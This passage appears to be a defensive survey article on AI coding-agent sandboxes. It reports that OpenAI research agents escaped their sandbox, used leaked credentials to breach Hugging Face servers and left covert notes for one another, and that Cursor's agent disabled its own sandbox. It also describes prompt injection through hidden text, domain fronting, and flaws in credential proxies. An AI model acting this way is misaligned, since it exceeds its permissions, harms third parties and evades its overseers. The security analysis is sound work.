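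When the policy allows the whole site, this is not an escape, but it may be just as harmful. The user probably meant to let the agent download from GitHub, but the rule lets it exchange data with anyone who uses GitHub. A Docker post, summarised in @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, warns that a policy that blocks everything by default but has a long allowlist is closer to an open network than it looks.

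Code could also get past Vercel's firewall through domain fronting, a technique that relies on many websites sharing one network of servers. A program gives a host name twice, first unencrypted when it opens the connection and then inside the encrypted web request. Vercel's firewall normally reads only the unencrypted name, so code could give an allowed name there and request a different site inside the encryption. Many providers reject requests whose names don't match, but Vercel says its firewall does not prevent the mismatch by default.

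A firewall can check more of a request if it decrypts the traffic. Vercel lets customers choose domains for which the firewall ends the encrypted connection, examines the request, and opens a new connection to the real site. The customer can then require the domain name inside the encrypted request to match the one visible outside it, or allow uploads to one web path and refuse the rest. Programs in the sandbox must accept a certificate that Vercel's firewall issues. Most do so automatically, but a program that keeps its own list of trusted certificates needs extra configuration.

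Tuttle also recommends changing the policy during the work. A sandbox can have access to a package registry while installing dependencies and lose it before running code the agent wrote. This suits a build with clear stages, but a coding agent's work often has no clear stages. The agent may find mid-task that it needs another package, and someone then has to reopen the network.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

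If code in the sandbox can't read a key, it can't send the key anywhere. Several sandboxes now use a credential proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. Code inside sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds one after checking that the request is going to an approved service.

Vercel's firewall can do this for selected domains. Cloudflare (2026) announced a similar system in April, in which each sandbox gets its own temporary certificate authority so that the proxy can decrypt requests. Customers can replace a key without changing the sandbox, because the key is stored outside it.

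Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, shows the risk of keeping credentials inside a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the security company BeyondTrust ran commands in the service's code sandbox by hiding them in the name of a package to install. BeyondTrust did not escape the microVM, but it could read temporary Amazon credentials inside it. The attack worked only if the customer had attached permissions to the sandbox and let outsiders influence the package name. Those permissions determined what an attacker could do with the credentials elsewhere in Amazon's cloud.

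Stolen keys are valuable because they work from anywhere, and thieves use them quickly. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys in 300 public Docker images over four months. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), someone tried every Amazon key in the first 100 images within 15 minutes, and the median time was 51 seconds. The OpenAI and Anthropic keys lasted longer, but thieves eventually emptied those accounts too.

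The experiment suggests that a developer can't count on noticing a leak and revoking the key in time. An attacker who tricks an agent into sending a key doesn't have to search for it. The experiment doesn't measure how often sandboxes leak keys, because the images were public.

Vercel's credential proxy cannot add passwords to Postgres connections, so an agent that uses a Postgres database may still need the password inside the sandbox. The proxy is also a privileged program that holds the secrets the sandbox was built to protect and acts on requests from untrusted code.

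### Docker's credential proxy and a changed kit

CVE-2026-136998 was a flaw in Docker's credential proxy. Users of Docker Sandboxes can install agent kits made by third parties, and a kit can specify which services need a key and where to send it. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains what went wrong:

1. The developer approves a kit that uses, say, Anthropic's service. Docker records the domains that may receive the Anthropic key.
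2. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the kit, publishes an update that sends the requests to another server.
3. On the next run, Docker checks that the developer has approved the Anthropic service, but does not compare the new destination with the recorded domains.
4. The proxy adds the real key and sends it to the attacker's server, without asking the developer.

The key never entered the microVM. The log recorded only that Docker had allowed a connection, not that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator checking it later would have seen an ordinary entry.

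Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest lists 13 services that shared the faulty code, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, and says the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Docker introduced the flaw in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now checks the approved destinations each time and treats a key with no approved destination as missing.

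Earlier in the year, Docker had added a related optional check to a test version of release 0.33.0. When the user created a sandbox, it dropped any key whose destinations the user had not approved. A check at creation can't cover later changes, so the repaired proxy needs to check the destination every time it uses the key.

In most of these flaws, the user or the tool gives permission to a name, and the data goes to whatever that name turns out to refer to.

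| Flaw | What the tool approved | Where the data could go |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's wildcard list | A host name with a permitted ending | The domain before the null byte |
| Vercel's certificate leak | The first server's host name | Another server that the first one contacted |
| Docker's credential proxy | The name of an AI service | The address in the kit's latest version |

Docker's lookup flaw is a variation on this pattern, because looking up a name was itself the leak. Claude Code's empty-list flaw doesn't fit, since it involved no name and the code failed to turn the limits on.

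Symbolic links cause a similar problem with files, but a tool can open the file once and keep using it. A network tool can partly solve the problem by interpreting the name once and connecting to the destination it checked, which would have stopped the wildcard attack. It still can't control what an approved server does next, as the Vercel case shows.

### Using a key without stealing it

Hostile code can still use a key while the sandbox is running, even if the credential proxy always checks the destination. If the proxy adds a GitHub key to every request to GitHub, a hijacked agent can use it to delete a branch or read another private repository. GitHub can't distinguish these requests from the agent's assigned work, because both carry a valid key.

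Docker's sandboxes have this limitation with SSH keys. The private key stays on the host, but the sandbox can use a program there to prove the developer's identity, so tasks such as pushing code still work. According to @IT, Docker describes this as a key that code can borrow but not take away. The network policy then has to limit the damage, and Docker allows SSH connections only to an address and port specified in a rule.

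Narrower permissions help with both theft and borrowing. Vercel's proxy can be set to add a key only to requests with a certain path and method, so code might be able to submit results but not read anything back. The customer has to write these rules carefully, because a request that matches no rule still goes to the allowed site without the key unless a final rule rejects it.

The decoy experiment offers some support for restricting the keys themselves. In its second round, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had locked-down permissions, and according to Help Net Security nobody spent any money with them. But a coding agent's key can't be restricted that far, because the agent needs it to call a model or push code. A hijacked agent can use those same permissions to run up a bill or push the attacker's code.

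## Agents that find their own way out

In most of the attacks described so far, an outsider's text led an agent to do something its user had not asked for. But an agent can also cross a boundary because the boundary blocks its task, as Cursor's agent did when it switched off the sandbox that had stopped an installation. Researchers also test whether models can escape by telling them to try. Evidence from these situations is easy to mix up. A model that escapes on request may never try it unasked, and a hijacked agent may only be following an attacker's plan.

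| Situation | Main evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steers the agent | The prompt-injection attacks on coding tools in the earlier sections | Which flaws a hijacked agent could use |
| The boundary blocks the task | Cursor's agent, and OpenAI's internal agents in 2026 | Whether a model crosses a boundary unasked |
| Researchers tell a model to escape or attack | SandboxEscapeBench, and OpenAI's Linux run | Whether a model is able to do it |

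### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get out of containers with known weaknesses. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), published the test, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

Such a test has to stay safe when the model succeeds, so the researchers put one sandbox inside another. The model runs commands in a container, which runs in a virtual machine. To pass, the model must submit a secret line of text from a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, and the researchers know of no flaw that would let it go further.

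The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and should escape, but not which weakness they planted. In most tasks, the model starts as root inside the container. The 18 public tasks are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, based on how long a security professional experienced in container escapes would need.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
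| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Privileged mode, or access to Docker's control socket |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | One dangerous capability left on |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | The runc flaws of 2019 and 2024, or older kernel bugs |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Flaws in Kubernetes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Complex kernel or container-software bugs |

In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and never solved a task at level 4 or 5.

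GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Another possible reason is that in 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped running commands before its budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 also refused some tasks outright. Its score may therefore understate what it could do with a more persuasive prompt.

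Within two months of publication, the researchers tested four newer models and raised the token limit to 100 million, 40 times the earlier limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times in all, a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed 30 to 32 times. Because the token limit changed, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

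The sandbox crashed in all of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. The model had typically crashed it with an exploit early in the attempt and could not run any more commands after that. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack.

Repeated attempts are cheap, with many runs in the first round costing about $1. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget grew by the same factor. If a model has a 40% chance of exploiting a particular flaw in one attempt, and attempts are independent, five attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation doesn't apply to the 40% score at level 3, because that score averages seven tasks, and a model may always solve some of them and never solve others.

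The results apply to unmonitored containers with a known security hole. The researchers did not test escapes from the virtual machine itself or from the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandboxes that coding tools use. But some of the planted mistakes are common on developers' machines. One of the easiest tasks gives the container access to Docker's control socket, the same service that Lisichkin used to get out of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum.

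During development, models also found four routes to the secret text that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login details for the virtual machine rather than the planted flaw. The models had been told to get the text, so this was hardly disobedience, but it does suggest that a capable model will try whatever it can access, including parts of the setup that its designers had not considered part of the test.

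### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox without anyone telling them to. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task gave the agent a target to exploit, but the rest of OpenAI's network and the internet were off limits.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI stresses that the agents were running in an internal research environment, not in Codex or another shipped product. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the evaluation would measure the models' full abilities.

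The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network. On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet through the server, which made it another confused deputy.

Agents then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to their tasks. They found Hugging Face passwords and keys that other people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in the company's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers, gain root access on at least one machine, and download four private code repositories.

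The agents were looking for answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That matches OpenAI's data on which tasks led to the trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join these discussions.

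The agents communicated by leaving notes on Artifactory, where OpenAI had not expected any messages. According to OpenAI, messages from other agents helped lead models away from their assigned goals. This makes it harder to distinguish an agent that acts on its own from one that someone else has steered. An agent that reads such a note and joins an attack is much like a victim of prompt injection, except that another agent wrote the text and no outsider planned the result.

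The evaluation was about hacking, but OpenAI traced this behaviour back to ordinary training tasks. In May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents it could not access, so it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no control for that, so the agent obtained root access in its test environment and changed the time. The training process rewarded results of this kind, and OpenAI found that agents probed their environment more often as one of the training runs went on.

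OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, for an independent analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. The breach of Hugging Face therefore has outside scrutiny, but the description of the earlier training comes from OpenAI alone.

### A known flaw on OpenAI's own machines

On 19 July, agents in a sandbox on OpenAI's systems found that the host machine ran a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They fetched an existing exploit and adapted it to the host. The exploit let them escape an Artifactory container and gain root access on the host, and from there they moved to other connected systems.

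This exploit played no part in the Hugging Face breach, although both incidents appear in the same report. The breach depended on previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, whereas a kernel update would have stopped this exploit. SecurityWeek reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* that CISA added the bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and that there seem to be no other reports of attacks using it. Unusual activity that day set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach.

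It is unclear how likely a shipped coding tool is to behave this way. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym tasks with the program and instructions that surround a model in Codex. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. Instructions reduce the number of attempts, but the model can still ignore them, and they do not limit what an attempt can reach.

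### The Linux run

Later in the year, OpenAI deliberately used an unreleased model built for security work to examine the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated search for flaws that allow local privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user becomes root. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) says the search took place in mid-October on the latest kernel. The target machines ran a common desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on.

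1. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user's programs can reach, about 7% of the kernel.
2. A second group examined this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours.
4. Further agents wrote 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Some relied on the same flaw, and OpenAI counted 948 distinct ones.
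5. The system wrote a patch for each of those flaws. Human researchers review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

The run cost $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,279 for each of the 948 exploits. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. The cost per exploit therefore fell by more than half in three months. These averages exclude human review. The searches also aimed to find as many flaws as possible, while an attacker who needs only one could stop at the first success.

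The exact total is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 still reached root, so the mistake affected the count more than the danger, and OpenAI has since added a separate check. The company has withheld the technical details for safety, which also makes the results hard for others to verify. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the post reads like guerrilla marketing for the new model, but that the results can't be ignored. Anthropic, a competitor, had already reported that Mythos Preview wrote privilege-escalation exploits for Linux on its own, which gives OpenAI's results some support.

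### Sandboxes that share the kernel

Like Copy Fail, these exploits attack the kernel that bubblewrap, Landlock and ordinary containers depend on. The Linux run suggests that such bugs are much more common than the occasional famous one implies, and that finding them no longer takes a specialist months of work.

Some of the 948 exploits would probably fail as sandbox escapes, because OpenAI tested them from an ordinary user account, which usually has more rights than a sandboxed command. A seccomp filter may block a system call that an exploit needs, or the sandbox may withhold a network feature or device. The total doesn't show how many would fail. But coding tools can't block very much, because compilers and test suites use a large part of the kernel. Claude Code's optional filter is meant to block Unix sockets, so it probably leaves most of the kernel accessible.

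OpenAI, quoted by The Indian Express, says that for the near and medium term, a low-privileged account on a system without the latest patches should count as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. A developer who runs an agent directly on Linux can act on this by installing kernel updates promptly. A microVM gives better protection, provided the host itself enforces the limits on shared folders. The run examined only Linux, so it doesn't show how many similar flaws macOS has.

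The same run could make all these sandboxes safer, since each patch, once it reaches a machine, also closes a route for attackers. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux and had patches waiting for another 43. People were reporting and discussing a further 299 in public. Some of this work was independent of OpenAI, because not all the flaws were new.

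The maintainers were already busy. In April, InfoQ (2026) reported that, according to the maintainer Willy Tarreau, the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and most were now correct. At that rate, 948 reports would be three to six months' worth. OpenAI says it is sending the most serious flaws first, as the Linux community suggested. It has sent hundreds so far, and someone has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else.

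### Were the sandboxes just badly built?

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, argues that talk of escaping models is a distraction. The chief executive says many sandboxes are poorly built and easy to leave, and that the Hugging Face incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". The chief executive accepts that the models are good at hacking and can be dangerous, but says buyers have no standard way to tell a strong sandbox from a weak one. Coder has a commercial interest in directing attention to the environment, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

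To judge OpenAI's setup, the article uses a public scoring system called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. It rates each of seven layers, such as network access and credentials, from 0 to 4:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the program inside could ignore the limit.
- 2 means that software enforces the limit in a way the program can't bypass, though an operator could change the settings.
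- 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can lift it once it applies.
- 4 means that the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox at all.

OpenAI's network limit scores 2, and its handling of credentials scores 0 or 1. According to the article, the public disclosures it used had too little detail to score most of the setup.

OpenAI's technical report supports much of the criticism. Many research workloads shared a single Artifactory credential. The server meant to keep agents away from the internet could connect to outside addresses, and on 19 July at least one machine lacked the fix for a public kernel flaw. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several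 warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. After the incident, the company required microVMs for all workloads in that research environment and removed Artifactory from it.

Better configuration alone would not have been enough. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. The company rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access on the virtual machine containing their sandbox. Outbound network controls blocked one of them from connecting until it found a way through Artifactory.

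SandboxEscapeBench comes closer to a fair test of the objection, because its sandboxes stayed the same while the models changed. The strongest models in the first round never solved a level 4 or 5 task, but within two months of publication Mythos Preview had solved all of them. Mythos Preview had a larger token budget, which accounts for some of the gain. Still, whether a sandbox is good enough depends partly on the model inside it, so the models can't be dismissed as a distraction.

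OpenAI's Linux run also raises doubts about the taxonomy's scores. The taxonomy gives a 3 to limits that the kernel enforces, including namespaces, Landlock and seccomp, on the grounds that nobody can undo them. The machines in the run had a current kernel and standard protections, but the model still found hundreds of ways to become root, which may be enough to undo those limits. MicroVMs and credential proxies can get a 4, but these can fail too. Claude Cowork's virtual machine and Docker's proxy both gave access to things they were meant to protect.

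The article's most useful criticism is that the taxonomy does not measure how quickly an operator can shut down an agent or replace stolen keys after a sandbox fails, or how long an alert takes to reach a person. OpenAI says its new monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the June alert came two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

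## How these escapes differ from browser and container escapes

Many of the mistakes behind the coding-tool escapes also appear in older browser and container flaws. The table below compares the main cases, starting with one from Chrome and two from containers. The CWE numbers come from NVD, MITRE and OSV and, for Copilot, from Callahan (2026).

| Case | What was confined | Wrong assumption | Trusted helper | Type of weakness | Did the enforcing mechanism break? | Repair |
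|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome: leaked handle | A web page's renderer | Every handle value from a renderer is ordinary | Browser process | Unfiltered special value | Yes, its messaging code | Patch to Chrome |
| Containers: Copy Fail | Programs in a container | The kernel writes only to disposable memory | None | Kernel memory error | Yes, the kernel | Undo the 2017 change |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Code in a container | Only trusted callers reach the host service | Service that fetches images | CWE-22, path traversal | No | Fix to the service |
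| Codex: working directory | Shell commands | The model's folder is the user's folder | None | CWE-20, improper input validation | No | Boundary set from the user's starting folder |
| Cursor: working directory | Shell commands | A command's folder is inside the project | Cursor's sandbox launcher | CWE-22, path traversal | No | Version 3.0 |
| Codex: Git options | Shell commands | A display command only displays | Git | Unchecked options | No, the command ran outside it | Check of the options |
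| Claude Code: missing settings file | Shell commands | The file already exists | Claude Code's hook system | CWE-501, trust boundary violation; CWE-668, exposure to the wrong sphere | No | Version 2.1.2 |
| Cursor: Python environment | The agent's file changes | The project's interpreter is the user's own | Python extension | Program treated as project data | No | Version 3.1.2 |
| Cursor: symbolic link | The agent's file changes | A path that Cursor can't resolve is safe | Cursor's file tool | CWE-59, link following | Yes, Cursor's path check | Version 3.0 |
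| Coding agents with Docker Desktop | Shell commands | Contacting Docker is harmless | Docker | Access to a privileged service | No | Patch to Cursor; Codex refuses sockets by default |
| Claude Cowork: SharedRoot | Code in a virtual machine | The agent never becomes root there | None | Kernel memory error | Yes, the virtual machine's kernel | Cloud sessions by default |
| Claude Code: wildcard list | Network connections | The end of a host name shows where it leads | Network proxy | Two readings of one name | Yes, the proxy's check | Version 2.1.88 |

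In six of the nine rows below Copilot's, the part that enforced the limits worked as configured. None of the nine attacks needed a flaw in Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a hypervisor. These well-documented cases aren't a random sample, and kernel flaws such as Copy Fail threaten some of the same tools, so the count doesn't show which kind of attack a developer is more likely to face.

### Text in place of a first exploit

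A browser attacker usually needs a memory bug to run arbitrary machine code in the renderer before they can start attacking the sandbox. Coding agents run arbitrary commands as part of their job, as the many table rows with shell commands show, so the sandbox is the first technical barrier in a coding tool rather than the second.

An attacker can get that far with text alone. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group behind the Copilot attack, hid instructions in a Word document as white text on a white background. These instructions could make the assistant run the attacker's code as soon as an employee uploaded the document for an ordinary task. SecurityWeek describes the attacks on Cursor's working directory and symbolic links as "zero-click", although the developer still had to make a request that led Cursor to read something the attacker controlled.

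Anyone can write a malicious instruction for a coding tool, whereas writing a memory exploit takes skill or a capable model. The instruction is less reliable, though, because the tool's model may ignore it, while a good exploit tends to work on every machine running the same vulnerable version.

Containers are a closer match because they often run an attacker's code from the start. But someone who starts a container has chosen to run a program, while a developer who asks an agent to summarise a bug report has not chosen to run anything in the report.

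### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each untrusted document an agent reads has a 1% chance of hijacking it, and that each document's effect is independent of the others. The chance that the agent reads 300 documents without a hijack is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

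The 95% figure assumes that each document has an independent chance of hijacking the model, which is doubtful. An attacker may plant the same text in many documents, and a model that ignores one copy will probably ignore the others. If the model reacted identically to all 300 documents, the chance of a hijack would stay at 1%, so similarity between the documents lowers the chance from 95% towards 1%.

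The 1% figure also depends on the project. It may be far too high for an ordinary project, since most documents contain no hostile instructions, and too low for a targeted one, because an attacker can test text against the same model and plant only what works.

A hijack becomes an escape only if the boundary has a usable flaw. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, the overall risk is 0.951 × 0.10, or about 9.5%. The 10% applies only once because a given version of a tool either has the flaw or doesn't. Multiplying it into each document's chance first would treat the flaw as if it could appear and disappear between documents, and would overstate the risk at about 26%.

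A better model gives less protection as the agent reads more documents. If it cuts the chance of a hijack to 0.1% per document, the risk over 300 documents falls to about 26%, but over 3,000 documents it rises back to 95%. Halving the chance of a boundary flaw halves the overall risk however many documents the agent reads.

### Influence over the limits

In the two working-directory rows, the model supplied a value that helped set its own sandbox boundary. A page in Chrome or code in a container normally can't do this, because another program sets its limits before it starts.

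OpenAI's fix for Codex took that value out of the model's control, so this weakness isn't inherent in coding agents. But an agent can still ask the user for wider access. Chrome's file picker gives a page only the file the user chooses, whereas an agent's request may be a command whose effects the user has to work out. Lisichkin's attack on Cursor showed that a dangerous command can look ordinary.

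Instructions about what an agent may do are no substitute for an enforced limit. Rashidi describes a test, with no attacker involved, of how often agents take unrequested actions during harmless tasks. It covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent seems to have relied on that sentence instead of working out the limits from the task, so its restraint depended on the prompt's wording.

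### Output that the host runs

The escapes in the settings-file, Python and Git rows all depend on a program outside the sandbox acting on something the agent wrote. A browser can do most of its work without leaving a program on the user's disk. Downloads are the main exception, and Chrome restricts them. A coding agent mainly produces code, which it puts in a folder that the developer's other programs already trust.

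Build servers are a closer precedent, since they also produce programs that other machines run. Cohen and colleagues point out that a team can log the build-server step that uses an agent's output, and that an online service can check such output at the interface that receives it. On a developer's machine, a local program can pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, in the same user session, with no network connection in between. The operating system doesn't supply an obvious checkpoint there, so the vendor has to create one.

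### Harm after the session

The escape in the Claude Code settings row is delayed, because the planted hooks that NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* describes ran only when Claude Code restarted, which could be hours or days later. Deleting the sandbox in the meantime would not stop the hooks from running if the planted file stayed in the project.

Other attacks can also be delayed. To exploit the 2019 runc flaw, an attacker replaced a program that the host would run later, and malware has long hidden in files that run at login. A planted project file is harder to notice, though, because a developer expects an agent to change the project.

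Rashidi traces several such problems to tools that check an authorisation once and then trust it indefinitely. Docker's credential proxy, for example, relied on an old approval after a kit had changed the destination. Rashidi also cites two Claude Code flaws that let a project run code, or send out Anthropic API keys, before the user had agreed to trust the project.

### Access that the work requires

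Chrome's renderer can display a page with almost no permissions because the browser process fetches what the renderer needs. A coding agent needs more access because it has to read source code, install packages and often authenticate with a key. The Docker and wildcard rows in the table describe attacks that used access developers had reason to grant.

In 2025, Simon Willison, who helped create the web framework Django, named a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": privileged access to data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Ori Lahav of Rubrik told reporters in Tokyo in November 2026 that the three things that make AI useful create the risk, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026).

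Withholding access can keep coding agents from finishing their work. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, gave agents a set of coding tasks, many of which needed a file or tool outside the obvious starting set. The agents completed 97% of runs with broad access, but only 21% when they had just the starting set and no way to ask for more. The tasks were chosen to expose this problem, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday work.

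Programs in containers also need databases, passwords and network connections. But a web server's needs stay much the same from day to day, so an operator can usually list them before starting the server. An agent's needs change with each request and sometimes halfway through one.

### The case that little is new

Lahav said in Tokyo that AI sandboxes are in principle the same as conventional containment environments, and he blamed the Copilot sandbox's failure on an unnecessarily wide attack surface. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) likewise describes familiar techniques with broader consequences.

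Much of the table supports this view. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and Garfinkel was struggling with symbolic links in 2003. MITRE classifies Cursor's link flaw as "link following", a category that also fits Garfinkel's examples. Rashidi reports that a contestant at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 won $40,000 for breaking Codex with a single flaw in how it neutralised special characters, which is also an old type of mistake. GitLab's *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる* likewise argues that existing controls still work if designers account for what each approved service can itself reach.

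But a CWE number describes the programming mistake, not how the attacker reached it. If text gives attackers a new way to reach an old mistake, the number stays the same, so these attacks would look familiar in the catalogue even if something important about them had changed.

Lahav's description also fits Copilot better than a coding tool. Copilot's code runner had no developer's editor reading the sandbox's files from outside. Microsoft closed that escape by fixing the host service, much as a patch closes a container flaw.

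Three of the differences are best seen as differences of degree. An agent can influence its own limits because of a design mistake that vendors can fix. Delayed harm has many precedents. Server programs also need access, though an agent's needs are greater and less predictable than those of a typical server program.

The other two differences from ordinary browser and container use are differences in kind. First, reading a document can make the agent run commands from the document's author, even though nobody chose to run a program. Browser makers can patch the memory bug that lets a page take over a renderer, but no comparable patch makes a language model reliably separate information from instructions. Second, the product is meant to write code where programs with the user's full rights will act on it. Vendors would still have to manage both problems after fixing every flaw in the table.

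### Remedies from browsers and containers

Much of the older engineering applies directly:

- **Setting limits before untrusted input arrives**, as Chrome does for a renderer, prevents the working-directory attacks.
- **Opening a file once and keeping the reference**, as runc now does in places, prevents a link from changing the file between the check and the write.
- **Blocking host services by default** stops the Docker attack unless the user grants access.
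- **Having the host enforce shared-folder limits** contains an agent that becomes root in a virtual machine, as in SharedRoot.
- **Giving the sandbox its own kernel** keeps a flaw such as Copy Fail away from the host's kernel.

These measures offer much less protection against a planted Python interpreter that the developer's editor later finds in a shared folder and runs. A microVM passes the file to the host because sharing files is part of its purpose.

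It is also hard to say how much protection each layer adds. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation and six on access control and found that none compared an isolation system with an access control system on the same test. A vendor choosing between a stronger virtual machine and finer permissions therefore has no direct comparison from those papers to use.

### Tracking which files an agent wrote

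The record of each file's origin that Cohen and colleagues want coding tools to keep is called provenance. A tool could use such a record like this:

1. The sandbox labels every file that the agent or one of its commands creates or changes.
2. The label stays with the file when something copies or renames it.
3. Before an editor or Git runs the file, or follows a setting in it, the program checks the label.
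4. If the agent wrote the file, the program asks the user or runs it inside the sandbox.

Monitoring what happens to files after an agent writes them avoids the need to predict which files are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues say their company's monitoring product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether something then ran. They say this approach would have caught the sequence in each of their escapes, even if nobody had known in advance that Git's fsmonitor setting mattered. They publish no detection or false-alarm rates for the product.

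A label is useful only if it survives ordinary development. macOS already tags files that sandboxed programs create, but Lisichkin escaped Antigravity by building an application on a file system that couldn't store the tag. Git also doesn't normally carry such tags between machines when developers share their work. Files that both the user and the agent have edited are even harder to label. If the agent changes one line in a settings file that the user wrote, labeling the whole file marks the user's lines as suspect too, while labeling individual lines would require tracking each one through later edits.

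Too many labels would also recreate the approval problem. After a few weeks with an agent, much of a project's code might carry the agent's label, and a developer who sees warnings at every test run will soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to check the label only when a program is about to run something automatically, and not when the developer deliberately starts a program.

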